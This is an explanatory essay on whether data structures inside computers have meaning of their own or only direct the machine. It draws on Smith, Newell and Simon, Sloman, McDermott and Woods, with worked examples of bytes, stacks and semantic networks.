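# Do the data structures inside a computer mean anything, or do they only tell the machine what to do?

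## The question and the terms it needs

A computer program may hold a record labelled DOG, a table of rooms or a list of customers. The people who write and use the program take these structures to stand for dogs, rooms and customers. The machine that runs it copies, compares and changes patterns of electrical charge. Philosophers of mind and of computing disagree about whether such structures mean anything apart from what people read into them, and whether they can mean anything to the machine. One common reply is that they are only instructions to the machine.

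A two-line program raises the question. One line stores the fact that REX's kind is DOG. The other is a rule to print BARKS if an animal's kind is DOG. The word DOG reminds the programmer what the record is for. It also makes readers think of dogs, so they can object to the rule because basenjis hardly ever bark. The machine uses the word in neither way. Before the program runs, a compiler (another program) translates its text into numerical codes, and DOG may become 17. The machine then checks whether the number in Rex's record equals the number in the rule and, if it does, prints BARKS.

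### How the machine handles the pattern

Most computers still follow, in outline, a plan that Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann set out in a 1946 report to the US Army, *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*. A special-purpose machine can have its instructions built into its structure, but a general-purpose machine has to store them. Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann proposed storing them in the same memory as the data. This memory was to hold about 4,000 numbers of 40 binary digits each, in places numbered in series. Programmers now call the number of a place its address. Instructions, or "orders", are also numbers, in a code that the circuits respond to. A control unit fetches the order at place n, acts on it, and normally goes on to place n + 1.

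Suppose that in the dog program, cell 200 holds the number for Rex's kind and cell 201 holds 17. The order in cell 100 copies the contents of cell 200 into the arithmetic unit, and the order in cell 101 subtracts the contents of cell 201. If the result is zero, the order in cell 102 sends control to cell 110, where the orders that print BARKS begin. Otherwise, control passes to cell 103 as usual. (The 1946 design made such jumps depend on the sign of a number, but many later processors can also test for zero.) A program can also rewrite its own orders by putting a newly calculated address into an order, so that the same sequence works on a different part of the memory.

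In their report, Burks and colleagues wrote that the machine needs a unit that "can understand these instructions". They used "understand" to describe a circuit in which different incoming patterns open different electrical paths.

A trained neural network usually runs on the same kind of machine, and its instructions are largely multiplications and additions. It differs in where its numbers come from. Programmers fix the network's layout and a training procedure, which adjusts many numbers, called weights, in small steps so that the network's outputs fit its examples better. When a picture or a sentence comes in, the network combines it with the weights to produce further numbers, called activations. Nobody has labelled any of these activations DOG. If a certain pattern of activations has to do with dogs, researchers have to discover that, whereas the author of the two-line program decided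 it.

### Words for meaning

A *representation* is a state or structure that stands for something, whether or not it does so correctly. A fuel gauge is one example. The *vehicle* is the physical item that does the representing, in this case the needle in its position. The *content* is what the representation conveys or is about, for instance that the tank is half full. A stuck needle still has content, even when that content is false.

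Content differs from *reference*, the relation between a symbol and the particular thing it stands for. *Intentionality* (Speaks, 2007) gives the example of "Dolly the sheep" and "the world's most famous sheep". Both phrases may refer to the same animal, yet a person can believe that the world's most famous sheep is famous without believing that Dolly is. The name "Zeus" has content but no reference, because Zeus does not exist.

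*Syntax* is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them by form alone. A child adding 27 and 35 in columns can write down the 2 and carry the 1 correctly without thinking about what the digits mean. *Semantics* is the relation between symbols and what they mean, such as the relation between the blue lines on a map and the rivers they stand for. Computer scientists also use "semantics" for a description of what a program does, which often causes confusion.

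Most of the dispute concerns the remaining pair of terms, *derived* and *original* meaning. Philosophers call aboutness "intentionality" (the word has no special link with intending to do something), and many hold that there are two kinds. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) give the example of ink marks about Napoleon's exile on Elba. The marks are about Napoleon because people who have beliefs about him use them, in a language, to communicate. Their meaning is *derived* because they have it only through people using or interpreting them in a certain way. A hiker's belief that rain is coming seems different, since nobody has to interpret the belief for it to be about rain. Meaning that does not depend on an outside interpreter is called *original*, or "intrinsic" by the philosopher John Searle.

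Dennett and Haugeland then imagine someone loading an encyclopedia into a computer and turning its index into a question-answering system. On the usual view the system is still a tool, even if naive users might take it for another thinker, and its answers are about things only in the way the printed volumes were. Dennett and Haugeland call this a persuasive theme but not really an argument. They also call another approach promising. On this approach there is no such distinction, and the representations in human heads have no special, original kind of meaning either. So the definitions leave open whether anything has original meaning.

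### Smith's hypothesis

In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1982) precisely stated an assumption that, by his account, most AI researchers of the time already shared. According to this knowledge representation hypothesis, any mechanically embodied intelligent process contains structures that "we as external observers naturally take to represent" what the process knows. The hypothesis also holds that, regardless of how we interpret them, these structures "play a formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows that knowledge (quoted in Rapaport 2004, *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis*).

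Smith's example is a process that knows that dinosaurs were warm-blooded. It answers questions about where dinosaurs probably lived and assesses theories of their extinction. If the hypothesis holds, the best explanation of how the process works will identify an ingredient that people understand as the statement that dinosaurs were warm-blooded. That ingredient will also help produce the answers, and would do so even if nobody had ever read it as a statement.

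Being readable as knowledge and causing behavior are separate properties, and many things have only one of them. A programmer can write "dogs bark" in a code comment, which anyone can read as knowledge, but the compiler discards it and the program behaves the same. A camshaft is essential to how a car runs, but nobody reads it as a statement about anything. The hypothesis requires one structure to have both properties, and to cause behavior independently of how anyone reads it.

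Smith did not endorse the hypothesis. He saw no reason to accept the strong version, that knowing requires representation, and was sceptical even of the weaker version, that someone could build a knower out of representations. He adopted the hypothesis in his thesis to work out what it amounts to. He also played on the word "interpreter", which programmers use for the part of a system that carries out expressions in a language such as LISP. Given (+ 2 3), the interpreter returns 5, and, in Smith's words, "the last thing it knows" is that the numeral 2 denotes the number two.

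### Four claims in one remark

The statement that data structures are only instructions to the machine can mean any of four claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The *formality claim* is that the machine's steps depend only on the form of its symbols, never on what they mean. In the dog program, the subtraction gives zero because 17 matches 17, and it would still give zero if 17 were the code for teapots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* finds in Alan Turing's work the basic insight that a mechanism can duplicate any operation that is sensitive only to syntax. Smith thought people in computing were so used to this idea that they had forgotten it is a major claim. He also argued that calling a process formal grants that its materials have some meaning, because nobody can treat an eggplant or a waterfall formally when it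 has no meaning to disregard.

The *borrowed-meaning claim* is that any meaning a machine's constructs have comes from its designers and users. The Open University's *Interpreted automatic formal systems* describes a computer's results as having "a meaning for us". In Smith's example, a home computer gives the address of a friend's farm as the west coast of Scotland. The computer prints characters it stored as numerical codes, and Smith connects the word "Scotland" to the country. The thesis describes people as having "semantic originality", which computers do not have, "at least not yet". The "not yet" limits the claim to the machines of 1982 and leaves open whether later ones could have it.

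The *operational-meaning claim* is that a construct's meaning for the machine is what it makes the machine do. On this view, DOG does mean something to the machine, roughly "go to cell 110". *Linguistic and Computational Semantics*, a short paper by Smith from the same year, separates two things that this claim combines. An expression's declarative import is what it stands for, and its procedural consequence is what happens when the machine processes it. For example, a LISP expression that sets a variable to 2 and adds 1 to it stands for the number three, returns the numeral 3, and leaves the variable changed. The machine does only the last two. Smith complained that computer scientists' use of "semantics" had become so operational that it distracted them from the significance people give to the structures. Smith (2026), in *Computational Reflections*, makes a similar complaint about the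 theory of computing as a whole.

Smith thinks the operational claim reverses the order of explanation. The designers of LISP made (+ 2 3) yield 5 because they already took it to name the number five. A defender of the claim can answer that this describes LISP's history, and that the finished machine runs the same way whatever its designers had in mind. The defender can also cite Smith's own observation that a programmer in 3-LISP, the language he built in his thesis, can set x to 3 and test whether x is 3, but has no way to assert that x is 3.

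The *observer claim* goes further than the others. It holds that even whether a machine runs a program or follows an instruction depends on an observer's description. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Theory of Mind* mentions the worry behind it, that walls and buckets of water might also count as carrying out computations. Smith held a milder, related view. People explain a car by forces, heat and combustion, but they explain a calculator by saying that one part divides and another holds the sum. Smith therefore took "computational" to describe explanations rather than objects. Someone can agree with that and still hold that the charges in the calculator move the same way when nobody is watching.

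The formality claim does not imply the borrowed-meaning claim, because a process that runs on form alone could still have meaning of its own. Suppose, as the knowledge representation hypothesis would have it, that a person's thought that the sun will soon set comes from an inner process that responds only to the shape of structures in the head, including one for the fact that the sun sets every evening and one for the fact that it is now tea time. The formality claim would then be true of that person, but the thought would still be about the sun without any outside reader making it so. The supposition may be false, but it is not contradictory, and some philosophers have held both that thought is formal and that it has original meaning. Smith cites Jerry Fodor for the formality condition, while Dennett and Haugeland list Fodor among the believers in original meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia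 of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* reports Haugeland's more hopeful motto, that if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself.

Something can also have borrowed meaning without taking any steps, formal or otherwise, as a printed cookery book does. Anyone who accepts the observer claim has to be careful with the original remark, because "it is only instructions" implies that following instructions is a plain fact about the machine, which the observer claim denies.

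### Content, understanding and consciousness

A structure can have content without understanding anything. Speaks points out that maps and fuel gauges are about streets and petrol, although they are not minds. People who tie aboutness to minds usually reply that the aboutness of maps and gauges is derived, which brings back the question of where original meaning comes from. Either way, showing that the 17 in Rex's record is about dogs would not show that the computer knows what a dog is. We would expect a computer that knew this to do much more, such as draw conclusions about dogs or notice a mistake about them.

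"The machine" can also refer to either the inner process that reacts to the symbols or the whole system that the process and the symbols make up. Smith illustrates the distinction with his own mind: he thinks of sunsets, while at most some part of his mind inspects a representation of one. The fact that an interpreter knows nothing about the number two therefore settles little about the system that contains it. Smith thought that outsiders to computing, including Searle, went wrong by missing this distinction. Searle, who uses his Chinese room argument to deny that running a program is enough for understanding, has a reply to this charge.

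Consciousness, in the sense of there being something it feels like to be in a state, is also different from having content. The needle of a gauge has content, but presumably there is nothing it feels like to be the needle. Itches and throbbing pains, which Speaks discusses, may be the reverse case. People certainly feel them, but philosophers disagree about whether a pain is about anything. Some say that it represents a part of the body, perhaps as damaged, and others say that it represents nothing.

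## Four bytes in memory: text, number or instruction

The dog program used 17 as a code for a kind of animal. In memory, 17 is a pattern of binary digits, and the same pattern can also be a character or part of an instruction. A PC with a 32-bit processor from the x86 family, which Intel began in 1978, might hold the four bytes 41 42 43 44 in memory. A byte is eight binary digits, and programmers usually write bytes in hexadecimal, or base sixteen, as here.

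In ASCII, a common code for English text, 41 is the capital letter A, 42 is B and so on, so the bytes spell ABCD. x86 processors store the least significant byte of a whole number first, an order called "little-endian", so as a whole number the bytes equal 65 + 66 × 256 + 67 × 65,536 + 68 × 16,777,216, or 1,145,258,561. A processor that stores the most significant byte first would read the same bytes as 1,094,861,636.

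The bytes are also a floating-point number, the usual format for numbers with a fractional part. One of the 32 digits gives the sign, eight give an exponent and 23 give a fraction. Here the sign is plus, the exponent gives a factor of 512 and the fraction is about 0.52546, so the number is 1.52546 × 512, or about 781.04.

Finally, the bytes are machine code. Each is a complete instruction to add 1 to a register, one of the small storage cells inside the processor. The registers are called ECX, EDX, EBX and ESP. (In most programs the last of these instructions would be a mistake, because ESP holds the address of the program's working area.)

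### What settles the reading

How the bytes are read depends on which circuit or routine uses them next. The processor keeps the address of its next instruction in a special register. If that register holds the address of the 41, the processor fetches the byte and sends it to a circuit called the decoder, which identifies the kind of instruction. If an instruction to add whole numbers contains the same address, the bytes go to the adder instead. A routine that prints text uses each byte to look up a letter's shape in a table.

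When a program operates on the bytes, the result depends on how it reads them. Adding 1 to the whole number gives 42 42 43 44, which would print as BBCD. Adding 1 to the floating-point number changes the second byte instead, giving 41 82 43 44. Converting the text to lowercase gives 61 62 63 64. Executing the bytes as instructions changes the registers and leaves the bytes as they were.

None of these circuits checks that it has received the right kind of bytes. If a programmer sends the text ABCD to the floating-point circuit by mistake, the circuit operates on the number 781.04. Attackers have often exploited this by sending a program "text" that was also machine code, then making the processor jump to it. Many processors now let the operating system mark a stretch of memory as non-executable. The mark is one more binary digit, stored in a table elsewhere, and it works because a circuit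 tests it before each instruction fetch.

Even as machine code, the same bytes can be read in more than one way. When an x86 processor runs in 64-bit mode, the bytes 41 to 44 are no longer instructions but prefixes that modify the instruction after them. White, in *The Elusive Low Level*, gives a similar case from MIPS32, another family of processors, where a branch (an instruction to continue from somewhere else) takes effect only after the processor has executed the instruction that follows it. Students often learn on a simulator that lets them switch this behaviour off, so the same program can run differently on the simulator and on the chip.

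### A stack stored in two ways

Most programmers seldom deal with bytes directly. They use *data abstraction*, which means defining a type of data by the operations allowed on it rather than by how the machine stores it. A stack, for example, lets a program push an item on, pop off the most recently added item, and test whether any are left.

One way to store a stack is in a row of cells, with a count of the items. Suppose the count is in cell 299 and the items start at cell 300. Pushing 5 and then 7 puts 5 in cell 300 and 7 in cell 301, and raises the count to 2. A pop returns the 7 and lowers the count to 1. The 7 is still in cell 301, but the next push will overwrite it.

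Another way is to use a chain of links, each a pair of cells that hold an item and the address of the link below. Pushing 5 might use cells 620 and 621. Pushing 7 might then put the 7 in cell 540 and the address 620 in cell 541. A separate cell holds the address of the top link, now 540. A pop returns the 7 and changes the top address to 620.

The two versions have almost no patterns in common, but a program that only pushes, pops and tests gets the same items back from both. In 1983 the computer scientist John Reynolds proved a general result of this kind. Informally, if a program uses a type of data only through the permitted operations, changing how the data is stored doesn't change the program's results, as long as the operations still behave the same way.

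We first pair states of the two versions. For example, a row with count 2 that holds 5 and then 7 goes with any chain that has 7 on top and 5 below. We then check that each operation, when started from paired states, ends in paired states and returns the same item in both versions. A program that respects the abstraction can only combine these operations, so the states stay paired however long it runs.

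This depends on the programming language enforcing the restriction. In a language that lets programs inspect any cell, a program could look in cell 301 and find the leftover 7. The theorem also doesn't cover running time or memory use. The chain needs about twice as much memory, and the row can run out of room.

White (2002), in *The Philosophy of Computer Languages*, calls two pieces of program *observationally equivalent* if swapping one for the other in any surrounding program never changes the output for a given input. White compares this to functionalism, the philosophical view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of the role it plays.

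Reynolds's result gives the operational-meaning claim some support, because the rest of the program depends only on the stack's operations and would behave the same if the stack moved to different cells in a different arrangement. However, the result doesn't cover what the items stand for. One firm might use the stack for parcels in a van, where the last one loaded has to come out first, and 7 stands for a parcel for Leeds. A text editor might use an identical stack for its "undo" command, where 7 stands for the deletion of a paragraph. Both stacks would satisfy the theorem. The van's stack would satisfy it even if someone had loaded the wrong parcel, which would make its record false. We would need a further argument to conclude that a 7 has no meaning beyond its part in pushing and popping.

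### Two kinds of semantics for programs

Computer scientists have theories that they call theories of meaning. One kind, an *operational semantics*, explains each construct of a programming language by a rule for what happens when a machine executes it. Turner's *Programming Languages as Mathematical Theories* gives such rules for a toy language. Its machine has named locations, where x holds 5, y holds 7, z holds 9 and w holds 7. To execute "x := y + z", the machine works out y + z in the current state, then changes x to 16 and leaves the rest of the state the same. To execute the loop "while B do P", it tests B. If B is true, it executes P and then the whole loop again, starting from the state that P produced. If B is false, it leaves the state alone.

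A *denotational semantics* assigns a mathematical object to every part of a program, from single variables to the whole. White recounts that Christopher Strachey, Peter Landin, Dana Scott and others began developing this approach in the 1960s. They started from the idea that a subroutine (a piece of program that other parts can call) denotes a function from its inputs to its result. Practical languages soon complicated this. Some subroutines never finish, so the possible results need an extra value, written ⊥, for "no answer".

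Some subroutines also call themselves. The usual one for factorials returns 1 when x is 0, and otherwise x times its own result for x − 1. Saying that it denotes the factorial function looks circular. We can avoid the circularity by treating the definition as an operation that turns any function F into a new function G, where G(0) is 1 and otherwise G(x) is x × F(x − 1). The subroutine then denotes a fixed point of this operation, which is a function that the operation leaves unchanged.

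Side effects cause more trouble. White compares two subroutines that both return x + 1, one of which also stores x in a variable that other parts of the program use. They compute the same function, but a programmer cannot safely swap one for the other. Their denotations must therefore include their effects on memory as well as their results.

Operationally, the four bytes 41 42 43 44 are a sequence of four steps. Denotationally, they are one function, which takes any state of the machine to the state with each of the four registers one higher. The bytes 44 43 42 41 perform the steps in the opposite order but denote almost the same function. The two functions differ because each addition also sets some status bits, including one that is on when the latest result was zero, and the final values of these bits depend on the last addition. A later instruction can test those bits, so a few programs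 would behave differently if the order were reversed.

White presents the study of meaning in philosophy and in computer science as separate projects with some shared history. Philosophers such as Donald Davidson and Michael Dummett used formal theories of meaning to study how language relates to reality. Computer scientists use theirs to show that two programs are equivalent, to justify rules for reasoning about programs and to design better languages.

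Turner argues that a theory of meaning for any language has to separate correct use from incorrect use, and that a physical machine cannot do this for a programming language. He relies on an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Real machines go wrong when wires melt or gears slip, but whether a given event is a malfunction depends on what the designer intended, and an eccentric designer might have wanted the wires to melt. If the meaning of "x := 10" were whatever the machine does, a machine that responded by putting 28 in y would be working correctly. Turner therefore takes the standard of correctness from an abstract machine. In that machine, after a program stores a value in x, looking up x gives that value, and every other location stays as it was.

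This is a problem for the simplest form of the operational-meaning claim. Its defender can say instead that an instruction means what it makes a *properly working* machine do. But something has to determine what counts as working properly, and if that is the designer's specification, part of the instruction's meaning is borrowed from the designer.

Turner's standard is real, but it covers only the machine's own store. If x is supposed to hold the number of free rooms in a hotel, the rules determine that 16 is the right result of 7 + 9, but not whether the hotel has 16 free rooms.

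### Smith's Computational Reflections

That gap is the main subject of Smith's *Computational Reflections*, which MIT Press published in May 2026, after his death. Smith thinks that computing always involves both mechanism, which works locally by cause and effect, and meaning, which can concern things far beyond the machine's reach. In his view, computer science has developed theories only of the mechanism, using words that once referred to the meaning.

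In one of his examples, a database accidentally gives Michigan State and Montana State the same label, MSU. A program checks whether two students attend the same university by comparing the labels, and returns TRUE. The answer is false, because the students are in different states. Yet according to the standard semantics of programming languages, the program has behaved correctly, since the "values" of the two expressions are labels inside the machine, and the labels match. Similarly, if a payroll program changes 5,000 to 4,000 in Robin's record, the standard semantics can describe the change to the data structure but not the cut in Robin's pay.

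Smith says that operational and denotational semantics are two ways of describing the same behaviour, one in steps and the other in mathematics, so it is no surprise that they agree. Smith warns that people who know some logic tend to assume instead that operational semantics resembles proof, which depends on form, and that denotational semantics resembles truth, which depends on the world. If that were right, a proof that the two agree would be a substantial result about how symbols match reality.

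Someone could object that denotational semantics does reach outside the machine, because it deals in numbers, which are not in any cell. Smith answers that numbers can be related to a machine's states in two opposite ways. Sometimes a state represents a number. If a program adds three and five and prints 7, the machine is wrong, because its output should match the sum. At other times, people use a number to describe a state, as they use feet to describe a plank's length. A programmer who wants to pick out the lowest three digits of a pattern needs the number seven, which is 111 in binary. Using eight would be the programmer's mistake, because the number has to fit the pattern.

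The rules for whole numbers in the language C suggest that Smith has a point. In one common type, which has 32 binary digits and no minus sign, adding 1 to 4,294,967,295 gives 0, and the definition of the language counts this as correct. The answer is wrong in ordinary arithmetic, but it matches what happens to the 32 digits when the final carry is discarded. Even so, C's designers chose these rules because people want to do arithmetic with the result, and for most sums C gives the same answer as ordinary arithmetic.

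Smith's other argument concerns the word "instruction". Suppose we call one part of a memory the program and the rest the data. Changing either part while the other stays fixed will usually change what the machine does. People call changing the data "running the same program on different data" and changing the program "running a different program on the same data", but nothing in the bit patterns requires this division. One could just as well say that the machine has a single long input, part of which somebody has held constant.

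The machine sends some bytes to the decoder and others to the adder. The marks against execution use this physical difference, but it does not match what people mean by "program". When a PC runs a program in a language such as Python, the usual system translates it into codes that another program then examines one by one. Those codes never reach the processor's decoder, so to the hardware they are data, yet people still call them a program. Smith is therefore right that the patterns alone do not determine whether bytes are program or data, and examining the circuits shows only what the processor will execute.

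Smith adds that an instruction is something a machine can carry out properly or fail to carry out. A bullet's shape affects how a window shatters, but the shape is not an instruction to the glass, and a plant that turns its leaves to the sun is not obeying it. Calling the four bytes an instruction therefore implies both that they cause four registers to change and that the registers *ought* to change that way.

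If he is right, anyone who says that data structures are "only instructions" has already described them in terms of meaning. The speaker can avoid this by saying that they are only causes of what the machine does next. That is a consistent position, but it is close to the formality claim, which does not rule out that the same structures also have content. (Smith's point is about the word "instruction". Whether it also takes an observer for a machine to be computing anything at all is the question raised by the wall said to run a word processor.)

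### Symbols that refer for the machine

Another reply to the borrowed-meaning claim is that people supply most of the meaning, but a few symbols refer to things without anyone's help. This reply builds on a definition from *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the Turing Award lecture by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (1975). An expression (a structure of symbols) *designates* an object if having the expression lets the system change the object or "behave in ways dependent on the object". Newell and Simon call this access to the object the essence of designation. If an expression designates a process that the system can carry out, the system can *interpret* the expression.

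The four bytes can also be read as an address, which fits Newell and Simon's definition well. An address on a 32-bit machine is four bytes long, so 41 42 43 44 can be the address of cell 1,145,258,561. Given these bytes as an address, the machine can change what is in that cell or act on what it finds there, so the bytes designate the cell. Similarly, the single byte 41 can designate the process of adding 1 to ECX, which the machine can carry out.

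*What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, by the philosopher Aaron Sloman (1985), uses cases of this kind to argue that symbols can have meaning for a computer itself. Sloman thought that addresses and operation codes (the parts of instructions that select what to do) have a simple meaning for the machine that uses them. He held that even computers without any AI program have a significant part of what human understanding involves. A filing cabinet also contains information, but he thought it understands nothing. He considered it a question of definition whether the computer *really* understands, though he thought an ethical question would remain.

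The comparison with the filing cabinet helps his case. A label on a drawer leads to a file only if a clerk reads it, whereas the address leads to its cell because of how the engineers wired the memory, and would still do so if everyone who knew about the wiring died. Even Jerry Fodor, who opposed explaining the meaning of ordinary words by what programs do, held that machine code is about the machine's own states.

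Smith partly agrees. He accepts that low-level instructions are about the inside of the machine, and that what they mean therefore almost coincides with what they do. He thinks this misled computer scientists, who turned a coincidence at the lowest level into a general account of meaning. He also distinguishes reference from access, since only access requires a working physical path. The word "Matterhorn" refers to the mountain even when spoken in a sealed room, and a program that models traffic in Bangalore would still model it inside a lead vault.

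We can test how far Sloman's claim holds by breaking the path from an address to its cell. Suppose one of the wires that carry addresses is stuck at zero. Two different addresses now lead to the same cell, so storing a value at one also changes what the machine finds at the other. This violates Turner's second rule. But if an address simply designates whatever it gives access to, both addresses designate the shared cell and nothing is wrong. We can call this a fault only by appealing to how the memory was supposed to work.

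Sloman's defender can point out that many computers test their memory when they start by writing different patterns to different cells, reading them back and reporting any mismatch. The machine can therefore detect the fault itself, which a filing cabinet cannot do. But the test compares the memory with a standard that engineers built in, and a machine without the test would be faulty in the same way.

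An old address causes a similar problem. A program may keep the address of a customer's record after another part of the program has deleted the record and reused the space for a list of prices. The machine follows the address and finds prices, so under the access definition the address now designates the prices. The programmer who fixes the bug will say the address was supposed to lead to the customer's record, but the definition doesn't account for what an address is supposed to lead to.

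"For the machine" can also mean two things. It can mean that the link between symbol and object works without an outside reader, a condition that addresses largely meet. It can also mean that getting the object right matters to the machine. Smith asked for this stronger condition. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes his earlier remark that most computational systems represent the world in ways that "matter to us, not to them". Sloman's argument gives no reason to think that it matters to a computer which cell it reaches, but his modest claim about addresses doesn't depend on that.

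### Beyond the machine's own memory

Newell and Simon wrote that a symbol system exists in a wider world of objects, and their definition of designation covers any object that the system can affect or respond to, including objects outside memory. On many computers, for example, storing a 1 at a certain address switches on a device such as a lamp. That address designates the lamp, or at least the switch, just as other addresses designate memory cells. If someone replaces the lamp with a fan, the same address designates the fan.

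The definition handles whole numbers badly, though a whole number is one of the most ordinary readings of the four bytes. Nothing the machine does can affect the number 1,145,258,561, and the number has no effect on the machine. A program that tests whether the number is odd responds to the last binary digit of the pattern. Its behaviour arguably depends on the number, since the answer would differ for an even one, but this dependence is not access. Claiming it also assumes that the pattern stands for the number, which is what the definition was meant to explain.

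Smith notes that Newell, in a later paper on symbol systems, said that designation was wholly defined within the structure of the system. This makes the definition clearer, but it no longer covers reference to things outside the system. If we keep Newell and Simon's original wording, we need to limit what counts as dependence. Suppose ABCD is a shop's code for a customer in Leeds. The computer uses the code to find her record and prints a bill from it, which she pays some days later. In a loose sense the computer has affected the customer, and its later behaviour depends on her. But it has also affected the printer and the postal worker who delivered the bill, and nobody thinks ABCD refers to them.

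If the customer moves to Spain or dies, the computer will keep printing the same bill until someone updates the record. ABCD is still the code for that customer, but the machine can access only her record, which hasn't changed. The record is about her because a clerk typed in her details and because the people who handle the bill know what a name and address on an envelope are for.

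## A semantic network with its English names removed

A customer code such as ABCD looks arbitrary, so few people would think a computer understands it. AI researchers of the 1960s and 1970s usually gave their data structures English names instead. Many of them stored facts in a *semantic network*, which Sowa defines in *Semantic Networks* (1987) as a graph structure that represents knowledge in patterns of interconnected nodes and arcs (also called links).

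In a small network about animals, one IS-A link might run from REX to DOG and another from DOG to MAMMAL, while a link labelled BLOOD runs from MAMMAL to WARM. To find out whether Rex is warm-blooded, a program starts at REX and looks for a BLOOD link. Finding none, it follows the IS-A link to DOG and looks again, then goes on to MAMMAL, where the BLOOD link leads to WARM, so the network doesn't need to store a separate fact about Rex's blood. In memory, each node is a group of cells and each link includes the address of another group, much as in the stack stored as a chain.

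In *What's in a Link* (1975), William Woods of the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman explained why this design was attractive. A list of facts needs a separate index to bring related facts together, but a network doesn't, because the links that state the facts also lead from one fact to the next. Woods called the assumption that one structure could both state facts and index them "an item of faith".

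### McDermott's renaming test

Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, thought that English names led his colleagues to overrate their programs. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he called such names "wishful mnemonics". One of his examples is a programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, and so assumes what the program was meant to show. In a passage that appears in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott advises calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believes it implements some part of understanding. Paine (2009), in a column that takes its title from McDermott's paper, reports that McDermott admitted to making the same mistakes.

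The test works on networks too. Suppose a program stores the idea that happiness is a state of mind as an IS-A link from HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. The language LISP has a function that makes up new symbols called "gensyms", such as G1073. If we replace STATE-OF-MIND with a gensym, the link becomes IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious".

If we rename a node everywhere it occurs, the program normally runs exactly as before, just as the dog program works with 17 in place of DOG. But a program that sorts its nodes alphabetically may put them in a different order, and one that answers "What is happiness?" by printing the name of a node will now print G1073 instead of STATE-OF-MIND. The change in the printed answer helps explain why such programs impressed people. STATE-OF-MIND makes sense to anyone who reads English, but the program only followed a link and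 printed the label at the other end.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, takes the test further in the essay *Truly Part of You*. If the link also gets an arbitrary name, the program contains only something like G1071(G1072, G1073). Yudkowsky writes that deleted English names "don't grow back", and nobody could tell whether the program was meant to be about happiness, apples or hamburgers.

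That is true of a single link, but less so of a large network. Suppose a network has a node for each of the 50 US states and a link between any two that share a border, and someone replaces all the names with gensyms. A reader who suspects that it is a map of the United States can put most of the names back. Only Maine has exactly one neighbour, so the node with one link is Maine and the node it links to is New Hampshire. New Hampshire's other neighbours are Vermont, which has three neighbours, and Massachusetts, which has five. The reader can continue across the country, but cannot tell Alaska from Hawaii, because neither has any links. The structure therefore carries some of the information that the names carried. However, the reader had to know the map already, and the same network could show which of 50 offices have a direct telephone line between them.

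Yudkowsky also proposes his own test, which is whether a system could regenerate a piece of knowledge after losing it. If someone deletes "Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen" from a program, the program can recover the fact only if it can add. The test is useful for telling a stored phrase from a working ability, but it's too strict as a test of meaning. Most people who know that Napoleon was exiled to Elba could not rediscover the fact if they forgot it, but their belief is still about Napoleon.

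### What a link means

McDermott removed the English names from a network, but Woods found that a network's meaning can be unclear even with the names left in place. In one of his examples, a node has a link labelled SUPERC to TELEPHONE (meaning that telephones are the broader category) and a link labelled MOD to BLACK. The node could represent the concept of a black telephone or the claim that telephones are black. If it represents the claim, it is unclear whether all telephones are black or only some.

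Woods found a similar problem in a list of facts about a man called John. The link HEIGHT leads to 6 FEET, which seems to be the name of a height. To record that John is taller than 6 feet, a programmer may put GREATERTHAN 6 FEET at the end of the link, but this is a condition that John's height meets, not the name of a height. To record that John is taller than Sue, the programmer needs a node for each person's height and a link between the two nodes. If the programmer then adds a HIT link from JOHN to MARY to record that John hit Mary, the labels change roles again, since Mary is not John's "hit" in the way that 6 feet is John's height. Woods wrote that readers' intuition about these differences was not enough, because the machine has to treat the links correctly.

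To clear up part of the confusion, Woods distinguished *assertional* links, which express a fact about the nodes they join, from *structural* links, which only help to define what a node stands for. The node S13472 stands for an event in which John sold Mary a book. Its links to SELL, JOHN, MARY and BOOK are structural, because without them the node would stand for nothing in particular. The HIT link is assertional, because JOHN already stood for John before anyone added the link.

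This difference can survive the renaming test. Suppose we replace every name in the telephone example with a gensym and ask two programs, in the new code, "Are telephones black?" One answers yes because its procedures treat the link to BLACK as a statement, while the other keeps searching because its procedures treat the link as part of a definition. The two networks look identical on paper, so any difference in what they mean comes from how the programs use them.

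How a program treats its links doesn't determine which things the nodes stand for. Woods considered the sentence "The dog that bit the man had rabies", which some systems stored as two facts joined to a single node for the dog. He asked how a program that received the facts on different days could identify them as being about the same dog. He suggested giving each node an extra link, called EGO, to record what the node was created to represent. The EGO of JOHN might be the man named John Smith who works in the third office down the hall. But a program would have to store that description as more nodes and links, and we could replace their names with gensyms too.

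Woods (2007) wrote in *Meaning and Links* that these ideas apply equally to tables with columns, records with fields and the objects of modern programming languages. In a staff database, for example, a column headed "Manager" may list the person each employee reports to or the person who approves their expenses.

### No notation without denotation

Two years after proposing his test, McDermott urged AI researchers to adopt logicians' standard way of saying what a notation means. *Tarskian Semantics, or No Notation Without Denotation!* (McDermott, 1978) refers readers to similar remarks by Patrick Hayes, who had defended the use of logic in AI. The method, which goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski, first assigns an object to each name and a property or relation to each predicate (a word such as "red" or "between"). Rules then determine when any sentence built from these parts is true.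 On this view, G1073 is as good a name as STATE-OF-MIND, provided someone has given such an account of its notation.

McDermott's main reason was practical. An account of when sentences are true lets people check whether a program's rules draw only true conclusions from true premises. His example is a predicate PTRANS, which holds if someone has ever moved an object from one place to another. From the fact that Ann moved a lamp to the kitchen, a program can safely infer that the lamp has been in the kitchen. A programmer who wants a rule that nothing moves unless somebody moves it might write that if the lamp has been somewhere else and Ann has never moved it to the kitchen, then it has never been in the kitchen. That rule is false, because Bob may have put the lamp in the kitchen, or it may have started out there.

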